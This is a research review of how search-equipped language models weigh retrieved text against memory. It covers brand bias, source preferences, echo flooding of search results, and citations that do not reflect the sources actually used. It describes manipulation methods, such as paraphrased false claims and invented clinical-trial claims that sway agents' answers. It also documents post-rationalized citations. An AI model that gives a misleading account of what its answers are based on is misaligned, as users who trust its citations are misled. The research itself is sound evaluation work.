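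In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 Italian shopping questions to three commercial systems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked with search off and on, and with and without a description of the buyer, ten times each, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched Google for its name. Popular brands had an advantage with search off, and turning search on did not reduce it.

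The models may still have used what they retrieved. Web pages also favour popular brands, so a model that copied its snippets could show the same bias as one that relied on memory. The overall bias could also stay the same if search replaced many individual brands with others of similar popularity. Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls in which it was allowed to, so most of its "search-on" answers used no retrieved text.

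A second experiment by Monaco and colleagues tested the effects of brand names and writing style separately. Four models ranked five product pages supplied in the prompt, with search off. When the researchers replaced the real brand and product names on one page with invented ones but kept the facts the same, the page fell in the rankings. Rewriting the page more persuasively without changing its facts made almost no difference. The Toronto swap moved descriptions between known brands, whereas this test replaced a known brand with an unknown one, so the fall could be due to prior knowledge of the real brand or to a bias against unfamiliar names.

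### Being retrieved and being chosen

A brand can be missing from a grounded answer because the search didn't find it or because the model passed over it. For a model that recommends only brands it has retrieved, the two steps multiply:

P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen | retrieved)

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, ingredients and number of reviews, the models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

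They then added a simple search step that passed the models only the products whose descriptions best matched the request. The real brand ranked 8.5th out of ten on average and never made the top five, so the models never recommended it when they saw only those five. When they saw all ten, they chose it every time. The search step didn't take fame into account, so the brand's advantage depended entirely on being included in the prompt.

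A model that chooses the known brand every time may have only a slight preference for it. Identical descriptions give the model no reason to prefer one product over another, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the choice depends on the prior. If the model always names its favourite, even a small difference in the prior could produce a rate of 100%.

To measure the preference, Chu and Hou gave an invented rival a small advantage in a choice between two products. A customer rating a tenth of a star higher raised the rival's average win rate from 6.0% to 64.3%. They estimate by interpolation that a lead of 0.075 stars is enough for the rival to win half the time. The results varied widely by model. With a lead of a tenth of a star, the rival won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even with a larger lead, it won at most about 43% of the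 time with Claude.

Unsupported claims also swayed the models easily. When all ten products were in the prompt and one rival's description cited an invented clinical trial and the involvement of dermatologists, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 19%. The models therefore followed the text when it seemed to distinguish the products, whether or not it was true.

Evidence from commercial systems is less controlled. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) analysed 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models to questions that didn't name the brand being tracked. The data come from Aiso Boost, a company that sells brand monitoring. The following rates are for answers where the model's search queries didn't name the brand either. When the brand's website was not among the listed sources, GPT mentioned the brand 2.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8%. When the website was listed, the rates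 were 49.0% and 58.4%.

How often GPT had mentioned a brand in earlier answers to the same question made a large difference. When the brand's website was among the sources, GPT mentioned the brand 25.1% of the time if it had rarely done so before, and 82.0% if it had done so at least half the time. Tannenbaum calls this record the prior, but most of those earlier answers could also have drawn on searches, so the record mixes the model's memory with whatever the search engine usually returns, including other websites' praise for the brand.

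Of 160 ChatGPT answers to questions from parents, the 40 that cited no sources come closer to a baseline without retrieval. The tracked brand appeared in none of these 40, while one competitor appeared in 30 and another in 28. This pattern is consistent with ChatGPT answering from memory, though it may have searched without citing the results.

### Recommended brands with no trace in the log

In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of unsupported entry that the Toronto researchers counted. They work at Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how AI models present brands. They checked whether each recommended brand's name appeared in the search queries, the retrieved web domains, or the titles and text of the snippets. For Anthropic's models, 43% to 52% of recommended brands appeared in none of these, compared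 with 8% to 29% for OpenAI's models.

Jack and colleagues call this a one-sided signal. A high share is consistent with recall from memory but doesn't prove it, because the log left out the full text of pages that the models opened, and a brand could have appeared under another name. In the Toronto experiment, the researchers knew everything that GPT-4o had received, so a name missing from that text was stronger evidence of recall. If the log captured less of what Anthropic's models read, that could explain part of the gap between the companies.

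A low share doesn't prove that a model relied on retrieval either, because the snippets may mention a brand that the model would have recommended anyway. The method also counts a brand's appearance in a search query as evidence of retrieval, even though the model may have put it there from memory. In a sample of runs by GPT-5.4-mini, 60% to 71% of the queries that named a brand were in the first batch of searches, before any results had come back. Jack and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on retrieval. Monaco and colleagues take brand names in a first query as a sign of prior knowledge, which seems more plausible, since the model could only have got them from memory or the user's question. The figures for OpenAI's models may therefore understate their reliance on memory.

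Lists also vary from run to run. Jack and colleagues cite earlier work by Jack in which two runs of one model on the same question overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61 on average, so an overlap of 0.55 between a grounded and an ungrounded list could be ordinary variation. In their own data, lists from the two companies' models overlapped by about 0.35. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both without search, agreed on the most-mentioned brand more often than either agreed with Perplexity, which searches every time. Retrieval could explain this, but so could any other difference between Perplexity and the other two systems. Isolating the effect of retrieval requires comparing the same model with search off and on.

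### Preferences for named sources

Models also have prior beliefs about the publishers of snippets. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning, labelled with different news outlets, academic journals or online shops, and asked which was better. If the labels had no effect, the models would choose each source about half the time once the order of the texts was balanced. Several models, mostly the larger ones, strongly favoured particular sources.

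Some of these preferences were sensible. The models chose papers labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by its full name, but 53% when it was identified by its handle on X.

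The researchers also used real news from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names changed the choices substantially, and swapping them led models to choose more articles that now carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

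Because the hidden and swapped versions used the same articles, the test isolates the effect of the name better than an audit of live search results could. The effect may not be a mistake, since an outlet's record is evidence about the quality of an article. The preference also doesn't simply follow how often a name appears in training data. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC ranked high with lower counts.

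With real outlets, a model may also remember the story or the outlet's politics. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product and compared the probability of each answer with and without source labels:

source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables alone)

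This paired probe changes only the label. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users, and all 13 tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers asked the models directly which source was more credible, the answers usually matched this behaviour. But in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly favoured the opposite source, so asking models about credibility can't replace testing their behaviour.

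When the same claim from a less credible source appeared more than once, models could come to favour it over a government agency's or newspaper's claim, reversing their preference for institutions. This matters for retrieval because search results often contain pages that copy one another, and the copies add no evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences.

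## Agents that run their own searches

An agent chooses what it reads, whereas in most of the experiments so far the researchers chose the snippets. The agent writes a query, reads the results and opens some of the pages, then repeats these steps until it answers or reaches its step limit. Its prior beliefs can therefore affect which text it reads as well as how it interprets that text.

Suppose a model believes that Argentina are world champions. It might search for "Argentina world champions squad" and get pages written before the 2026 final, while a search for "World Cup 2026 final result" would have returned a report of Spain's win. If the model answers "Argentina" both with and without search, it may never have seen the evidence it seems to have discounted.

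Search can also change many answers while hardly changing the score. *NoteVQA* (2026), a test built from questions people had asked in online communities, compared the answers of a large Qwen3.5 model with and without search. Search corrected 33 wrong answers and made 28 right ones wrong, a net gain of five on about 250 questions. The standard error is about eight questions, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The agent often settled on a wrong hypothesis early and used later searches to reinforce it.

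### How a hypothesis steers a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured which parts of a search a wrong hypothesis harms. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the models couldn't already know the answers. In each collection, some documents supported the right answer and others supported a wrong one. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also suggested the wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The model then had eight steps, and could use each one to search or to open a document.

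The table gives the effect of the wrong suggestion, in percentage points, on the six models whose accuracy clearly fell:

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in runs that retrieved contrary evidence | Fall in runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
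| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it but didn't open it. The other three affected models opened it nearly as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

These figures show that a hypothesis can steer a search, but they don't reliably indicate how strongly a belief from training would do so. The user supplied the hypothesis, so some models may just have been agreeing with the user. When the models stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. In addition, the search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the suggested name would favour documents containing that name.

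Reading more contrary evidence didn't reliably improve accuracy. Xiao and Yu told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. MiniMax then opened contrary evidence 7.0 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, although it opened contrary evidence about as often as before.

An agent must first decide whether to search at all. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored this decision by comparing it with the model's answer without retrieval, counting a search as unnecessary if that answer was right. Search-R1, an open model trained to search, searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them unaided. That label isn't available to an agent when it decides, and a search that confirms a right answer may be worthwhile.

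### Answering a browsing test without browsing

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that each combine several obscure clues. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. Scores have risen quickly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 91.2% for Kimi K3. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how much of these scores comes from searching.

The researchers first tested six recent models without any tools. They gave each model four attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if at least one attempt was right (pass@4). MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions, and the average across the six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%.

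Search added far more to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score than to MiniMax's, though the two ended with similar scores. With tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%, while MiniMax's rose 28.5 points to 73.0%.

Next, the researchers left search switched on but removed the evidence. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed library of documents, in which annotators have marked the ones that support each answer. With those documents gone, a search could return only irrelevant pages and pages that looked relevant but didn't help. Every model did worse than it had with no tools:

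| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Search with the evidence removed (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query had first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page. The share passed 60% late in the search. When a search returned supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in the models' reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

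*LiveBrowseComp* uses the term Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence for this pattern, in which agents guess from memory and then search mainly for confirmation. The query counts support the claim that agents guess from memory, but guessing isn't necessarily a fault. A question made of obscure clues gives an agent little to type into a search engine, so trying out candidate answers is a sensible way to begin. The low rate at which agents use the documents they retrieve is more worrying, though an agent may also pass over a document because it only repeats a clue already settled, or return to it after more than three rounds.

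### Why searching scored below not searching

Dependence on memory can't by itself explain the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%, because an agent that relied on memory for its final answer would have scored about the same in both runs. MiniMax solved 44.5% of all the questions without tools and still solved at most 8.0% of them after the useless searches, so it lost at least four-fifths of the questions it had been able to answer. The library contained nothing to support the right answers, but that was no reason to think they were wrong.

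Both readings can be true because they concern different steps. The agent draws a candidate answer from memory and searches for it, then keeps or drops it based on the results. An agent that thinks of the right name, searches for it, finds nothing and moves on to another name has relied heavily on memory when choosing what to search for and given it too little weight when answering.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable. Suppose an agent gives its candidate a 40% chance, and a search would turn up support 70% of the time if the candidate is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

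(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 18%

The agents could not know that someone had removed the evidence, so they had some reason to doubt their candidates. But a candidate with an 18% chance of being right may still be more likely than any rival, and if so, an agent that has to name one answer should keep it.

The prompts may explain part of the fall. The no-tools prompt instructed the models to commit to their best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt instructed them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. The scorer counted a reply with no definite answer as wrong, so an agent that left out a correct guess would have lost the point. Irrelevant documents had a similar effect in Cheng and colleagues' study, where they led models to choose "unknown" on questions they could answer.

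Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when the retrieved text is unhelpful. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open models passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. Gemma declined to answer 57.8% of the time and Nemotron 0.6%. The models had first answered all of these questions wrong, so declining was often the better choice.

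*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search also made models 12.8% worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions, so the prompts are only a possible cause of the fall. To separate the causes, an experimenter could use the same instruction in both runs, require an answer, and check whether the ungrounded answer appears in the agent's reasoning while it searches.

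### Questions about the last 90 days

The researchers then built a benchmark of 335 questions that models can't answer from memory, because each depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. The researchers dropped widely reported events, so a World Cup final wouldn't qualify. In one question, the solver must identify a short film from clues including a production company named after a 1970s budgeting method.

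Checkers removed any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes, and any for which older pages could replace all the recent ones. A separate group of people, who spent at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the average over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. The same 11 models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points.

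Lost knowledge can't explain the whole drop. If it did, MiniMax should have fallen much further than Kimi-K2.5, because it had solved more than twice as many questions without tools. Instead, MiniMax fell by 32.4 points and Kimi-K2.5 by 30.1. Obscure recent pages may be harder for the agents' search tool to find, even if people manage about equally well on both tests. Old questions can also leak. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents retrieving pages that contain a benchmark's questions and answers, which would raise scores on BrowseComp but not yet on a new test.

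The paper also concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new test was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.92, so the other ten models ranked fairly similarly on both tests.

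### What a no-search run adds

Each agent writes different queries, so researchers can't fix the snippets in advance. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) instead replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document in response to each query. The researchers controlled whether the document was true, relevant and from a trustworthy-looking source. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 200 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually combine facts from a few Wikipedia passages.

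GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly when every document was false, only about six points below the 65.5% it scored with no search. It could have answered most of those questions from memory, so the 60% score doesn't by itself show that the model is good at recognising false documents.

Search-R1 lost more accuracy. It answered 32.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without search. With false documents, it answered 10.5% correctly across the two sets combined, so at most 21% on HotpotQA.

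On BrowseComp-Plus, no system scored above 2% without search, and Rousseau and colleagues say that the material is too recent for current models to know. *LiveBrowseComp* contradicts this with no-search scores of 19.7% to 44.5%, though the models it tested were mostly much larger, had four attempts and had been told to guess. A no-search score therefore has to come from the same model with the same number of attempts, and can't be taken from another paper.

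DeepStress also separates wrong answers, which would mislead a user, from runs that end without an answer. An accuracy score counts both as failures. When every document was irrelevant, GPT-5-mini at high effort used up its 100 searches without answering in 70.0% of runs, while Search-R1 gave a wrong answer in 79.2%.

### Copies that hide the original

Pages that copy one another add no evidence, but they can push better sources out of the search results. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested this in *ECHOSPEC* with 1,114 questions that take several steps to answer. The agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, saw three per search and could search up to four times. The researchers added one to eight "echoes", or paraphrases of a false claim, and left the passage with the true answer in place.

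An agent counted as deferring if it answered correctly before the echoes were added and gave the false answer afterward. The first answer was also given with search, not from memory alone. In the main comparison, which covered three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Search-R1, one echo overturned 29% to 48% of correct answers and eight overturned 58% to 66%.

Whether the agent reached the original passage made a large difference. These are the results for one 7-billion-parameter model and two further-trained versions of it:

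| Agent | Reached the original, one echo | Reached the original, eight echoes | Deferred to eight echoes after reaching it | Deferred to eight echoes without reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.6% | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained with rewards for right answers | 72.0% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Trained with a penalty for wrong answers as well | 65.4% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

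Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that echoes work by keeping the agents from seeing it. Echoes also made the agents stop searching sooner. Search-R1 dropped from 2.49 searches per question to about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false.

Runs weren't randomly assigned to reach the original, so other differences between them could affect the comparison. Runs that reached it may have had easier questions, or a model that already partly knew the answer and so wrote a better query. Repetition also seems to have a separate effect. Among runs that missed the original, deference rose from 52–66% with one echo to 70–85% with eight.

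Training gives some further evidence. Yang and colleagues first had the model imitate searches that continued past the echoes. They then rewarded right answers backed by the original passage, gave nothing for abstaining on an answerable question, and deducted λ for a wrong answer. If the model has found the original and its answer has a probability p of being right, answering pays on average when

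p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

The researchers set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0.1, so the model should answer if it is at least about 9% sure. With the usual reward, λ is zero and any guess beats abstaining. Training with the usual reward cut the model's abstentions from 47% to between 3% and 14% on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted.

The new training lowered deference to eight echoes from 58.8% to 28.9% and raised the share of all runs that reached the original from 7.1% to 25.8%. Most runs still missed the original, so the agent probably also became less willing to repeat a claim it couldn't confirm. Accuracy with eight echoes rose only from 5.5% to 16.7%, so the agent seldom found the true claim when it resisted the false one.

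### Putting the evidence in the agent's hands

Pagadala and colleagues controlled access to the evidence directly, though with only 25 or 26 questions per model. When they placed the page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, the two agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, still opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Giving the agents the decisive passage at the start raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with giving them a neutral passage.

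Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 runs it had the decisive passage from the start, kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit, and returned no answer. An accuracy score would make this look like a failure to accept the evidence.

The researchers also tested reading alone, with no search tool. They took questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory, put the wrong answer back into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and supplied passages containing the right answer. When the earlier reply was confident, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. The other three models lost two points or less, so having stated a wrong belief did them little harm once the right passage was in the prompt.

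### Deleting one document and rerunning

A retrieved page can matter because of the search it leads to. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage that named the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. The agent then used her name in its next query and found the party.

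To measure this kind of influence, the researchers recorded an agent's search, deleted one document it had read, and reran everything from that step on. They did this for every document in the multi-step searches from a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which gave 23,322 comparisons. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, which could run up to four searches.

In each comparison, the researchers measured how the original run and the rerun differed in answer quality, the quality of the next query's results, and the number of turns. They rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added the three. A deletion that changed nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and a higher total means the document helped. They compared this total with a conventional measure of how much the document improves a model's answer when the model reads only the question and that document.

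The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. Of the documents the agent had read, 35.7% scored above 1.4 but didn't help the lone reader. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these bridge documents, and point out that their share isn't a separate finding. Only 3.3% of documents helped the lone reader and 36.9% scored above 1.4, so the share would be 35.6% if the measures were unrelated.

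The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers report no rerun without a deletion, so we can't tell how often the score would have changed anyway. They set the temperature to zero, which reduces randomness but doesn't remove it, and they expect the rest to average out. The remaining randomness would average out of a mean, but it would still push some documents above 1.4 by chance and pull the correlation towards zero. After a deletion, answers were very slightly better on average, while individual answers changed a great deal in both directions, a pattern that an unstable agent would also produce.

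The explanation for bridge documents has better support. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted how often names of people, places and things from the documents the agent read appeared in its next query. Names that helped distinguish relevant from irrelevant documents appeared 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This count doesn't depend on the reruns.

Rerunning takes a lot of compute. *LOTAPO* (2026), a training method, avoids it by deleting one search and its results from the finished record and recalculating the probability of the right answer. The later searches stay in place, so in the Hawaii example the passage naming the governor's party would still be there, and the passage that led to it would probably get little credit.

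## Whether a citation shows that a snippet was used

Search assistants usually attach citations to their answers, but a citation doesn't show that the model needed the page to reach its answer. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' votes on pairs of answers from models with web search, people tended to prefer answers that cited more sources.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the model to make the statement.

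A model that learned in training that Spain won the World Cup may correctly cite a report of the final even if it answered from memory and then looked for a passage that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation looks the same as one to a report the model used to form its answer.

A post-rationalized citation can also be incorrect. In Wallat and colleagues' example, a model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany cites a passage about the city's nightlife because the passage contains the word "Berlin". In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss found a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B that could produce such errors. It relies heavily on matching names to determine when to cite, and it can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

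A correct citation is enough for a reader who opens the match report and checks the result. Faithfulness matters to a reader who doesn't open it and assumes that the answer came from a current page. It also matters to an experimenter who wants to use citations to measure deference.

### Planting the model's own words

If a model cites a passage because it used that passage, adding a few words to a different one shouldn't change the citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages. After it answered, they copied a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens, to the end of another passage and ran the model again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports no claim on its own, so they took a citation to the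 altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else. These rates apparently cover only the reruns in which the model repeated the phrase (63% to 70% of the total), so the rates over all reruns would be lower.

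Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

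Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model cited a source it hadn't used. That is plausible, but the planted words might have influenced the second answer. The prompt also told the model to answer only from the passages, so citing a passage that now contained its words could count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this second possibility but haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

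The example also doesn't show that the first citation was unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article in the first run and then matched words when choosing a citation in the second. We would need a run that leaves out the passages to tell whether the model could already answer the question.

### A control with nothing planted

Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. They switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages per question, so that differences in searching couldn't affect the citations. The questions came from four datasets, three based on Wikipedia and one, RAGTruth, on other web text. The table gives the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to a previously uncited passage after the researchers planted four words in it:

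| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers didn't measurably reduce the rate, which isn't surprising because the rewards didn't depend on which passage the model cited. The only statistically significant difference was a 3.0-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches. The models also declined to answer different numbers of questions, with Search-R1 declining 42% of those from Natural Questions and Qwen2.5-7B declining 30%.

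The original test didn't measure how often a model would cite the chosen passage with nothing planted in it. Khan and Bhuyan added this control and subtracted its rate from the rate with planting. For a previously uncited passage, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and at temperature zero the model repeats its original answer. The 14.0% on Natural Questions is therefore entirely due to the planted words. When Khan and Bhuyan instead inserted a passage from another question, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 control cases.

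The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Qwen2.5-7B cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, 10 to 21 points below the control rate of 100%. The control rate was that high because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited and counted a citation anywhere in the answer. Without the control, the 79% to 90% would look like extreme post-rationalization, even though planting the words lowered the citation rate.

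Counting only citations on the sentence that supplied the planted words gave rates of 10.6% to 19.7%, and the control rate was near zero. Wallat and colleagues also tried to match citations to the copied phrase, so the same artefact may not explain their 55% figure.

A control is harder to run on a commercial assistant because its answers vary from run to run. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded searches by a GPT-5.4 agent and had the model write the final answer again from the same record. In a sample of these reruns, 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a given page changed, even with an identical prompt. A planting test on such a model would need repeated control runs.

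Selvam and Ghosh also found that a page's layout affects how many citations it receives. They chose 113 pairs of pages in which both pages supported the same fact, then rewrote one page of each pair either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, while citations of the other page hardly changed. It remained unclear whether structure made the model more likely to cite the page at all (the estimate was 4.5 points, with an interval that included zero).

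### Removing the passage

The planting test shows that a citation can move, but not whether the answer would change without the cited passage. A more direct test is to delete that passage, run the model again and compare the answers. If they differ more than answers from identical runs do, the passage affected the answer.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) delete each retrieved passage in turn and sort the passages by whether the model cited them and whether deleting them changed the output. In their worked example, a model had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Seven uncited passages counted as influential, while one cited passage had only a weak effect.

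This is slight evidence that citations miss passages that influence the answer. The score is based mostly on word overlap, so a deletion that only changes the answer's wording counts as influence. The cut-off is normally the median score, so about half of the passages in any example count as influential. Faizan and Alharthi didn't run the deletions on their full set of 7,405 questions, because each question would have needed about 11 runs.

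*OmniTrace* (2026) compares the parts of a source that a model cites with an equal number of parts picked by a method that traces influence as the model writes. Hiding the traced parts did 1.7 times as much damage as hiding the cited ones for documents and 3.1 times as much for audio, with no difference for video. Some citations clearly came from the instructions, since 32 of 120 audio answers that cited a time span repeated the example span in the prompt.

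Deleting a snippet can fail to reveal its influence when other snippets say the same thing. Suppose five snippets report Spain's win and the model cites the first. If the experimenter deletes that one, the other four still support "Spain" and the answer stays the same, even if the model took it from the first. Deleting all five turns the test into a paired probe. If the answer changes to "Argentina", the model depended on the snippets as a group, but the experimenter still doesn't know which one it used.

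Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long documents with charts and tables. In one survey report, the same result, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. For questions whose answer appears in several places, the researchers first covered the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence, then every location where they had found the answer.

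Of the answers that were correct with nothing covered, 76% to 94% stayed correct after the first step, depending on the model, but only 20% to 53% did after the second. Between 41% and 56% stayed correct after the first step but not the second, so covering only one location would not have shown that they depended on the document. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 initially correct answers per model. In a multi-step search, deleting a page can also change the agent's later queries, which makes the page's effect on the answer harder to isolate.

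### Changing the passage instead

Deleting every copy still won't change the answer if the model has memorized it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore replaced a number or date throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value, and from the passages if it gave the new one. They discarded most other replies, so their rate is essentially a memorization ratio.

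The rate ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. For example, when the altered passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, since an implausible date is easier to reject. An early version of the test mistakenly left the original values in passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% after the researchers corrected this.

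Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of claim. It must have missed the contradictions, because Abbas and colleagues had removed the original value from every passage. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That can happen in ordinary use, but not with these altered passages.

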